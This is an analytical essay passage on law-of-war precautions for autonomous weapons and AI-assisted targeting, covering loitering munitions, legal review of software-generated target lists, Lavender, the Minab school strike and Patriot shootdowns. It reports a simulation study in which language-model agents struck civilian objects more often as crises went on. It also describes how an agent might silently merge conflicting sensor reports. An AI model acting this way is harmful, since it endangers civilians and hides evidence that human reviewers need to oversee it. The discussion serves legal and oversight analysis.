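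Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on what the attacker stands to gain and how much harm a mistake would do. A single setting for the whole flight is hard to defend because a level that is acceptable over empty fields may be too low beside the village.

### Soldiers who surrender or are wounded

The law also protects enemy soldiers who are out of the fight, including those who clearly express an intention to surrender or are left defenceless by wounds. Brehm (2019) writes in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the campaign group Article 36, that attackers must do everything feasible to check that the law does not protect the people they target. If the commander had set the loitering weapon to look for armed soldiers instead of howitzers, any soldier who was a lawful target at 14:00 could have become protected by 15:40.

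In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) thinks it could be ethical to use a weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if its targets have little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. He expects weapons that operate for long periods to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender. An artillery shell cannot recognise it either, but the shell is in the air only briefly, whereas a loitering weapon could find soldiers an hour after they had surrendered.

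Recognising surrender is difficult because there is no agreed legal gesture for it. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may look like one about to raise it, and a wounded soldier may lie still or wave an arm in pain. The ICRC adds that sending out many weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could amount to denying quarter, meaning fighting so that no one survives, which is itself illegal.

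*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes the opposite side. It responds to the objection that machines miss the cues that identify civilians and surrendering soldiers, and concludes that modern autonomous weapons are a step towards less brutal warfare. This may well be true of weapons that attack radars or vehicles rather than people. For weapons that target people, someone would have to measure how often they recognise surrender and injury in realistic conditions, including smoke, darkness and enemy deception. Until then, a judgement made when the weapon is activated is a poor substitute for a person who can see the soldiers.

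### Calling off an attack

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack begins when a problem "becomes apparent". A commander who has a live picture from the loitering weapon and can call off the strike could notice the families at 15:40. If the weapon is out of contact, nobody on the commander's side will learn about them in time. Taken alone, the rule would reward a force for being unable to see its strikes, because it would never have to cancel one.

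Other duties close most of this gap. The ICRC argues that planners may have to choose a weapon that lets them intervene over one that does not. It also says that a weapon's automatic safety features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. For example, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, because it has lost its target. This feature would not make it turn away if a school bus parked beside a radar that kept transmitting.

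Because Kwik's grouping affects how often the duties to verify targets and cancel attacks arise, it would also give the commander fixed points for checking again. In the example, the commander would have to check again before the weapon struck near the village.

### What is feasible when no one has time

The drafters of Article 57 considered requiring attackers to "ensure" that they had correctly identified their targets. The United Kingdom objected that an absolute duty was unrealistic, and the conference instead required them to do everything feasible. According to Sari, attackers can consider the danger to their own forces, competing demands on reconnaissance and the weapons available when deciding what is feasible. A commander who checks as well as circumstances allow but still hits the wrong vehicle has not necessarily broken the rule.

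When there is no time for a human check, the law excuses its absence because the check isn't feasible, but the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks still apply. A ship's crew can let their defences fire at an object approaching at 900 metres a second, because its speed and course are strong evidence of what it is. A commander who has no time to distinguish howitzers from farm machinery, and whose weapon can't do it either, must hold fire.

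Whether a force can cite a lack of time that it created as a reason for skipping human review depends on what it could have done earlier. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon, specifically including one that engages too fast for anyone to intervene, cannot itself justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Sari disagrees with the ICRC on much else but takes a similar view here. He says that, other things being equal, people must take part in verifying a target if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine. He makes an exception where human involvement would slow the attack so much that almost all the military advantage would be lost, provided the machine can verify targets well enough and the benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

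Applying this means going back to the last point at which someone had a real choice. If the loitering weapon can send video to an operator but the enemy is jamming the signal, human approval of each strike is not feasible, although the commander must still consider whether to send the weapon at all. If the link works and the commander switches off human approval to strike faster, the commander has caused the shortage of time. That shortage excuses the lack of approval only if waiting for an operator would have let the howitzers escape or fire again, and even then the other conditions apply.

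The case is harder when an army bought weapons without a video link because they were cheaper, and the commander has nothing else to use on the day of the attack. Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, argues that states have a continuing obligation to develop the means of gathering the information they need, in proportion to their resources. If she is right, the government could be at fault even if the commander did everything possible. But Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and it has no rule on which weapons a state must buy.

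### Does the law reserve these judgements for people?

The United States does not think the law requires a person to approve each engagement. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the expert group in Geneva, it wrote that the main issue is whether machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. Its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) list one use of autonomy as engaging specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

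The best argument for this position is the wording of Article 57, which gives duties to people but does not say what tools they must use. Sari cites several scholars who read it this way. Marco Sassòli, for example, accepts that planners can be far from the attack in time and place if they set the weapon's parameters and make sure it has the information to apply them. The argument refutes the claim that the Protocol already requires a person to approve every strike, but it does not show that any particular weapon does what its commander intends. To judge that, the commander needs to know how the weapon performs against similar targets, in similar surroundings, with an enemy trying to fool it.

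The commander also needs reliable information when activating the weapon. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, notes that the main international policy discussions call for human judgement at or before a weapon's deployment. She argues that this judgement means little when AI agents built on language models have already decided which sensor reports to trust and what they mean. A commander told that the farmland is empty of civilians may have no way of knowing how the software reached that conclusion.

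The ICRC holds that the rules require human judgement in context. Facts such as whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees can change within minutes, and a general target profile leaves most of them out. This argument is persuasive for attacks on people and on civilian objects in temporary military use, but context matters much less for radars and warships. The ICRC's claim that such judgements cannot be reduced to formulas is partly a prediction about technology, so better software could weaken it. Its claim that only people may make legal judgements does not depend on the quality of the software, but the treaty does not contain that rule explicitly.

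The ICRC's view also contains a tension over timing. The ICRC wants attackers to keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, but it dates the legal judgement from activation, which in the example could be two hours before the strike. According to Sari, SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, treated it as an open question how long such a judgement remains valid. The answer has to depend on the place, since a judgement about an empty desert will last longer than one about a village in daylight.

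States have not settled the disagreement. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states pressed for a binding requirement of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at the expert group's March 2026 session. The June draft said that human judgement and control are needed but do not require constant direct control. It also called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", which Sari points out could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must answer for it.

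Turkey tried to establish the narrower meaning before the group adopted its final report. In a United Nations recording of the session, its delegate said that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. The delegate added that Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, did not accept the text as evidence of customary law. Statements like this make it hard to argue that the 2026 report created a duty to review every engagement.

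### Would machines comply better than soldiers?

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say the alternative is a frightened or exhausted soldier. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, quotes Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon official, who said of military robots in 2005, "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid." The entry also mentions research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A machine's records might be more reliable than soldiers' reports, if its owners keep them and let investigators see them.

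Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* also compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers on how well they can follow the law. The comparison is fair because the law has never required soldiers to be perfect. A drone has no life to lose, so its user can program it to wait when a soldier might shoot in self-defence. If a drone proved better than people at verifying targets in the same conditions, the duty to do everything feasible to verify them would count in favour of using it.

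Fear and fatigue explain only some wrongful strikes, though. Others come from bad intelligence or old maps, which an autonomous weapon would rely on too. A software fault can recur in every weapon that runs the same version, so it may cause more harm than one soldier's mistake. The ICRC also warns that enemies will try to hack and deceive these systems, which makes them less reliable in war than in peacetime.

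Supporting the argument therefore requires error rates for people and machines on the same tasks. Those tasks should include identifying wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as tanks on open ground. The comparison should also include a person working with the machine, since a commander can often choose that arrangement. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a tired 19-year-old at a checkpoint may still make more than an operator who watches its video feed and has ten minutes to decide.

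## Giving legal advice on targets proposed by software

When software only proposes targets, a person still decides on each attack, often after consulting a legal adviser. The adviser gets a file that analysts and, increasingly, software have put together, and rarely sees the target itself. It is hard for the adviser to ask about anything the file leaves out.

### Planned strikes

Armed forces choose, check, approve, strike and assess targets in a repeating sequence called the targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest publicly available American doctrine on targeting, divides the cycle into six phases, which can overlap. The commander's senior lawyer advises throughout on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are orders about when troops may use force.

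Suppose planners suspect that a warehouse at the edge of a town holds attack drones. The table follows the warehouse through the cycle. The doctrine sets no time limits, so the times in the last column are rough assumptions for a large air campaign.

| Phase | What the adviser sees | A useful question | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Draft orders and criteria for targets | Do the criteria describe only lawful targets? | Days or weeks |
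| 2. Target development | The target's folder and the no-strike list | What shows that the drones are there now? | Hours to months |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapon options and a civilian-harm estimate | Would a smaller bomb or a different hour do? | Minutes to hours |
| 4. Commander's decision | A summary and a ranked list | What has changed since the last check? | Hours, for many targets at once |
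| 5. Planning and strike | Recent images or video, if there are any | Has anyone looked at the building today? | Until it is too late to call off the strike |
| 6. Assessment | Images taken after the strike | Was it really a drone store? | Hours to weeks |

The adviser's best chance to catch a mistake is in phase 2. Analysts open an electronic folder for the warehouse, and the commander can ask intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that the building has the function the folder describes. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not do it for every target. The doctrine recommends it for targets that have a high risk of being misdescribed or may also have civilian uses. A validation board then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

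Staff also consult the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Some sites are listed for policy reasons, so attacking a listed site is not always illegal, as Germany pointed out in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016). The adviser therefore needs to know why a site is listed. A site may be missing from the list only because nobody has added it.

In phase 3, staff estimate civilian harm. The American method has several levels and produces a casualty figure only when the simpler levels leave a risk. In essence, the calculation is:

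expected casualties = civilians per square metre × area affected × share of them likely to be killed or injured

If the blast would reach 600 square metres of flats beside the warehouse, with one resident for every 30 square metres at night, 20 people are in danger. If a quarter of them would be killed or injured, the estimate is five casualties. With half the residents out during the day, the estimate falls to 2.5. Under the doctrine, the decision to strike cannot rest on the number alone, and cases above a set threshold go to the defence secretary or the president.

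This estimate covers civilians near the target and assumes that the target has been correctly identified. If the "warehouse" were a school with 200 pupils inside, the estimate would still be five casualties, because staff would not have counted anyone in the building as a civilian. The adviser therefore cannot infer from a low estimate that the building is a warehouse.

By phase 4, staff have condensed the folder into a short brief. The doctrine says the target file should include data on the target, weapon options, the harm estimate and attrition calculations, but it does not list the age of the sources as a separate item. It does say that intelligence agencies should be able to raise concerns again if considerable time has passed since validation, and an adviser can insist that they get that chance.

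### Targets that appear during operations

Forces use a faster procedure, called dynamic targeting, for targets they identify too late to include in the current plan, which usually covers 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against assuming that dynamic targets are always moving. Planners can schedule a strike on a mobile launcher, and forces can identify a building as a target at the last minute.

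The steps in targeting are to find a possible target, fix its position and identify it, track it, choose a weapon and get approval, strike, and assess the result. Suppose a drone crew sees men carrying long crates into a garage. A legal adviser in the operations centre may have the same video, a map and a few minutes to give advice. The adviser can ask how long the crew has been watching, who identified the crates as weapons, whether anyone else has gone inside and whether the strike could wait. Staff must estimate civilian harm from the same limited information.

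Under Italy's reservation to the NATO doctrine, forces should positively identify a dynamic target at the "fix" step. So someone has already decided what the garage is by the time the adviser hears of it. Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine accepts a less detailed description of a dynamic target than of a planned one, provided there is enough intelligence to meet the legal requirements. An adviser who thinks there isn't enough can say so, but must do so while the crew waits for an answer.

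### What software shortens and what it leaves out

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, cites officials who said staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The Air Force's experiments showed that other tools can match weapons to targets in seconds. Software has therefore shortened parts of phases 2, 3 and 4.

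It does much less to speed up checks that need new information, such as sending a drone to look at the warehouse or finding the analyst who wrote an old entry. As everything else gets faster, these checks become the main source of delay, and a commander in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

When software combines many feeds on one map, users can easily lose track of how old each source is. A symbol based on yesterday's video can look the same as one based on a ten-year-old report. This is a design choice and would be easy to change, since a program could show the date of the oldest important source on every file.

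Confidence scores are harder to present well. A program may report 90% confidence that an image shows a military-style building, but this doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the building is a lawful target. The score may depend on the shape of the roof rather than on who works inside. Talbert proposes hiding the score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, because people who see a number first tend to stay close to it.

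Talbert's main worry is that software removes options before the commander sees them. He distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, because a reviewer can't weigh an alternative that isn't on the screen. In a training exercise, his team used AI to follow a person through a hotel's cameras. The person lowered their head, wore a simple disguise and left by a side exit, and the system gave that camera's feed a lower priority. A later sensor alert suggested that the person had left, so an analyst rewound the footage and recognised their uneven walk. An adviser who receives a ranked list of targets has no similar alert that something is missing.

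Software can also remove conflicting evidence before the legal adviser sees it. Davidovic describes how an agent built on a language model might combine a radar reading of a vehicle at 45 miles an hour with a camera reading of 38 and report a single vehicle. This will often be correct, and it saves people from sorting out thousands of small discrepancies. But if there were two vehicles and one was a bus, the adviser would see only one on the map. To find the error, the adviser would need a record of which reports the agent had merged or discarded.

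Talbert wants doctrine to require systems to show uncertainty and competing explanations. He also suggests that the person who finds a target should not authorise the strike, and that the decision-maker should write one sentence on why the target qualifies now. He admits that these steps require time and staff, and that people under pressure may treat them as formalities. The written sentence would still help a legal adviser, who could easily see that "the software ranked it first" is an inadequate reason.

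### When targets outnumber reviewers

The law does not require a lawyer to review every strike, so a commander can ration the legal advisers' time, as long as the people planning each attack still verify the target. The table compares five ways of doing this for 1,000 targets. The hours cover only the legal review and assume that a full check takes half an hour, unless the text below gives another figure.

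| Choice | Hours of review | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of each target | 500 | Checks get shorter as the queue grows | Less time per file and almost no rejections |
| Sorting by risk | 275 | Dangerous targets look routine | Errors in the low-risk group |
| Advance approval of categories | A few per category | Staff stretch the category, or the facts change | Strikes hit objects outside the category |
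| Random sampling | 50 for 100 targets | Rare errors escape the sample | Wrong strikes after a clean sample |
| AI help with the check | 75 if it flags 150 targets | The tool misses faults or repeats bad data | Missed errors in test files |

Full review is safest if there are enough people to do it. A low rejection rate could mean that advisers are missing faults or that the files are good. Headquarters could find out by planting files with known faults, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and counting how many the advisers catch. Few armies seem likely to welcome this in wartime. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users' judgement. A former senior official told the outlet that demand for new targets grows once forces have worked through their original list, so the pressure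 on reviewers may increase after the opening days.

The figure for sorting assumes two hours for each of the 100 riskiest targets and five minutes for each of the others. This gives more time to apartment blocks and power stations, where the legal questions are hardest. But a school that the database lists as a naval building will probably go into the five-minute group, because the sorting relies on that label. Headquarters can discover such mistakes only by giving some of the supposedly easy targets a full review.

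Advance approval works best for objects that are military by nature. An adviser might approve strikes on missile launchers more than 500 metres from any building, subject to a civilian-harm limit. Someone must still confirm that a particular truck is a launcher and measure its distance from the nearest building. The approval becomes dangerous if ten successful strikes lead planners to apply it to a launcher parked behind a farmhouse.

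If advisers check 100 of the 1,000 targets at random and find nothing wrong, almost 30 of the others could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. If the advisers use the same outdated images as the planners, they may also have missed errors in the sample. Sampling is useful for auditing how a headquarters prepares its files, but it doesn't verify the other 900 targets.

For fixed sites, it would be sensible to check every target briefly against recent images and public maps, review the risky ones in full, and audit a random sample of the rest. At two minutes per target, the first check would add about 33 hours of work for the whole list, or little more than a working day for four people.

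### AI help with the legal check

Software could do some of that first check. NDTV reports that several targeting experts favour automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. After the Minab strike, Palantir added features to Maven that search for inconsistencies and facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the features had already caught some anomalies. There are no published figures for how many anomalies they missed or how many false alarms they raised.

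A program can help find a school on a map even if nobody trusts it to decide whether an attack is lawful. Someone can check the school's location, but proportionality requires a judgement about how much harm is too much.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as agents in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions over several turns as each crisis developed. Drinkall counted strikes on civilian and dual-use objects, and used a simulated civilian casualty value for each action to measure how much harm the models tolerated.

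All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini's 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A model that behaves well early in a crisis may therefore behave worse later, which a test with single questions would miss.

The results are a reason not to let such models plan attacks unchecked, but they are weaker evidence about legal advice, because the models were making decisions for a country, not reviewing a target file that someone else had prepared. They were also general-purpose products that newer models have since replaced, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. A more relevant test would give a current model and a group of military lawyers the same several hundred files, some with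 outdated images or a hidden school, and the same amount of time to review them. It should also test lawyers working with the model, because a model that finds more faults than lawyers when working alone might make the lawyers who use it less careful.

Someone must also decide what score is good enough. Opinio Juris connects this decision to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model the military uses, over who sets the limits for AI in war. The dispute began in February 2026. A supplier can refuse certain uses, but a commander cannot pass the duty to verify targets to the supplier.

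### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known case of mass review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system they said marked people as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites the +972 report when it warns that AI can become a "permission structure" for targets that software generates.

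Israel accepts that its army uses both systems, so the dispute is about what Lavender produces and how people check it. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly confirming that the person was male. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per target.

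The army told *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. Under its directives, analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

Both accounts could be partly true, since officers under pressure may not do what a directive requires. A 20-second check could be defensible if it followed a much longer review, although the officers described it as little more than a rubber stamp. Records of review times and rejected names would help settle the matter, but the army has not published them.

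The officers also said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found about 90% correct, after which the army authorised its wide use. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked. A reviewer cannot tell from the average which people these are, and confirming that someone is male barely helps, because most men in Gaza are civilians. If the officers' account is accurate, these checks fell well short of the duty to do everything feasible to verify each target.

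Less detail is available about how people checked the Gospel's proposals. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day. The army has said that the Gospel makes recommendations to an analyst and that the aim is for them to match the analyst's own identification. A match is good evidence if the analyst works without seeing the recommendation, but if the analyst sees it first, the match may only show that the analyst accepted it.

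### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The London group Airwars estimates that between 157 and 168 people died. It has identified 157 of them, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 26 staff, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

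Early on, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said that the Iranian regime was the only source for the death toll. Airwars has since collected names that leave little doubt about the scale of the deaths.

The evidence that the United States carried out the Minab school strike is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. A preliminary military inquiry also found the United States likely responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted this. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Officials speak of two Tomahawks, but the Associated Press could not verify how many weapons hit the school.

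The building was once part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security writes that satellite images show it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, yet the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. A commercial image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, while Bloomberg's sources mention only that the analyst noted modifications.

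The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that the planners' images were about seven years old and did not show the school. Images of that age would date from around 2019, when the playground was already visible from space. Either the images were older than reported, or someone looked at them and did not recognise a school. Using newer images would solve only the first problem.

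AI's part in the strike is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the mislabelled site went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. They said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

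Former officials told Semafor that people were to blame, not AI, because people had maintained the outdated data, according to Military Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't establish that Claude handled the school's file.

These accounts can be reconciled. People had applied the false label long before the war, so AI did not invent the target. But a list that took minutes to prepare gave staff fewer chances to notice that the label was wrong, and some of them apparently thought the software was checking it. The officials described an accumulation of small errors, which also included haste and cuts in civilian-protection staff.

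Whether the strike was illegal depends partly on what checks were feasible. Human Rights Watch argued in March that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions (*Iran*, 2026). In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, as having accomplished nothing for human rights.

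The finding that more checks were feasible is persuasive because the school was a fixed building, the United States chose the date of the attack, and commercial images and a US analyst's notes showed changes at the site. The finding of a war crime is harder to assess from outside because it depends partly on what the people involved knew.

The Pentagon's full report might answer that. Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the inquiry in March and said a general from outside Central Command would lead it. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials had described the inquiry as nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until after the elections. Draft House and Senate defence bills both included provisions to force its release.

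### New doctrine and fewer reviewers

The US revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, a few weeks after the Minab inquiry began. The Joint Staff called the revision the result of a multi-year process, and it is unclear whether the strike influenced it. The revision adds content on reducing civilian harm. According to NDTV, it warns forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keeps commanders responsible for following the law, whatever tools they use.

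The text also says that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not provide them. Legal advisers therefore have a general warning about over-reliance but no rule on how old a source may be or what a system must show them. Under the doctrine, AI is expected to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms. This would help in a case like Minab only if the data included the analyst's separate notes.

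The Pentagon has lost many of the people who could do these checks. It built up its civilian-harm teams after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The teams map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. In early 2025, Hegseth asked the main commands about cutting the programme. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that nine commands preferred the smallest cut offered, which would remove 65% of the staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

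Hegseth cut several teams by about 90% in total. Bloomberg's sources say Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, while Rose and Allam put its earlier full staff at 16. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials said it was unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. A former member of another office told the Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped that office from updating no-strike lists, which were already out of date. By August 2026, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

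Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in 2025. Rutledge, in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, reports that the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is also leaving, almost a year early. He gave family reasons, but other officers saw his departure as part of a worrying pattern. *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, published by Executive Functions, argues that the administration has filled senior legal posts with loyalists and rejected the practice of letting lawyers interpret the law with some independence. If so, an adviser who has time to find a problem may still hesitate to raise it.

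Pressure to change how lawyers work comes from military lawyers as well as politicians. Modirzadeh (2025) interviewed current and former military legal advisers from the United States and allied forces, and describes an effort to adapt how the law is interpreted to large wars against opponents such as China. These lawyers see a mismatch between current legal expectations and what forces could do in such a war. Their concern is more reasonable when an enemy makes checks impossible than when planners have had months to examine a fixed target.

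The government has also moved military lawyers to civilian work. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, reports a proposed inquiry into the use of roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special prosecutors. Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, refers to dozens of lawyers and reports that House Republicans removed a limit on the practice from a bill. Neither number is a count of lawyers who would otherwise have advised on targets, since many military lawyers handle courts-martial or contracts instead. The effect on targeting would depend on how many trained advisers each headquarters still has.

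## Supervising a weapon that acts within seconds

Planners and legal advisers can question a target before an attack. Once a weapon is selecting and engaging targets by itself, its supervisor is usually the only person who can prevent a wrongful strike. Fulfilling the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful depends on how quickly the supervisor can stop the weapon.

### How many engagements happen before a stop

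Stopping a weapon takes five steps. The times below are invented, and assume that the supervisor is already watching the right screen.

| Step | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Seeing that the weapon has engaged something unexpected | 5 s |
| Understand | Working out that this is an error and not a real threat | 8 s |
| Decide | Choosing to intervene | 3 s |
| Send the order | Pressing the control or calling the crew | 2 s |
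| Take effect | The signal arrives and the weapon stops | 2 s |

The total is 20 seconds, and the weapon keeps working throughout:

engagements before the stop works = engagement rate × total stopping time

If the weapon engages a target every 5 seconds and the stop takes effect 20 seconds after the first wrongful engagement, there will be four engagements, at 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The stop takes effect just in time to prevent a fifth. A better stop button would barely help, because pressing it takes so little of the 20 seconds. A display that cut the time needed to understand the error from eight seconds to three would prevent one engagement.

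If ten weapons ran the same faulty software at that rate, they would carry out 40 wrongful engagements before a single order stopped them all. Limiting one weapon to one wrongful engagement would require a wait of at least 20 seconds between targets. Preventing even the first would require the weapon to show its intended target 20 seconds before firing, which is impossible when a missile-defence crew has only 7.5 seconds left to decide.

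The calculation also assumes that the supervisor notices the error. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, described his operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens.

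### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. A person must approve its actions in semi-automatic mode but only supervises them in automatic mode. Hawley explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded air, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its approach after crews used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

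On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer classed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, as it began its descent. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

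Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 study by Paul Scharre for a Washington think tank, says that it was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator approved the shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". In practice, semi-autonomous and automatic operation can be close. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, finds that human approval can shrink to a time-limited veto when a system works at machine speed.

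The British inquiry found several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although only Iraq's were relevant. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification method, and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

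US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British findings criticise those rules and the training, so they don't contradict this conclusion.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, interference between radars apparently produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, died.

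Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers this hindsight because he doubts that the crew knew what they had fired at. In terms of the stopping calculation, they had a working control but hadn't got past the second step. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings.

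The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped them all. Patriot also hit two allied aircraft, which flew 41,000 missions in total with the rest of the allied force in the same period. That is about one error per 20,000 missions, but two of 11 engagements, or 18%. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even rare errors produce a large share of the alarms, so a crew should doubt an alarm more than the system's overall accuracy suggests.

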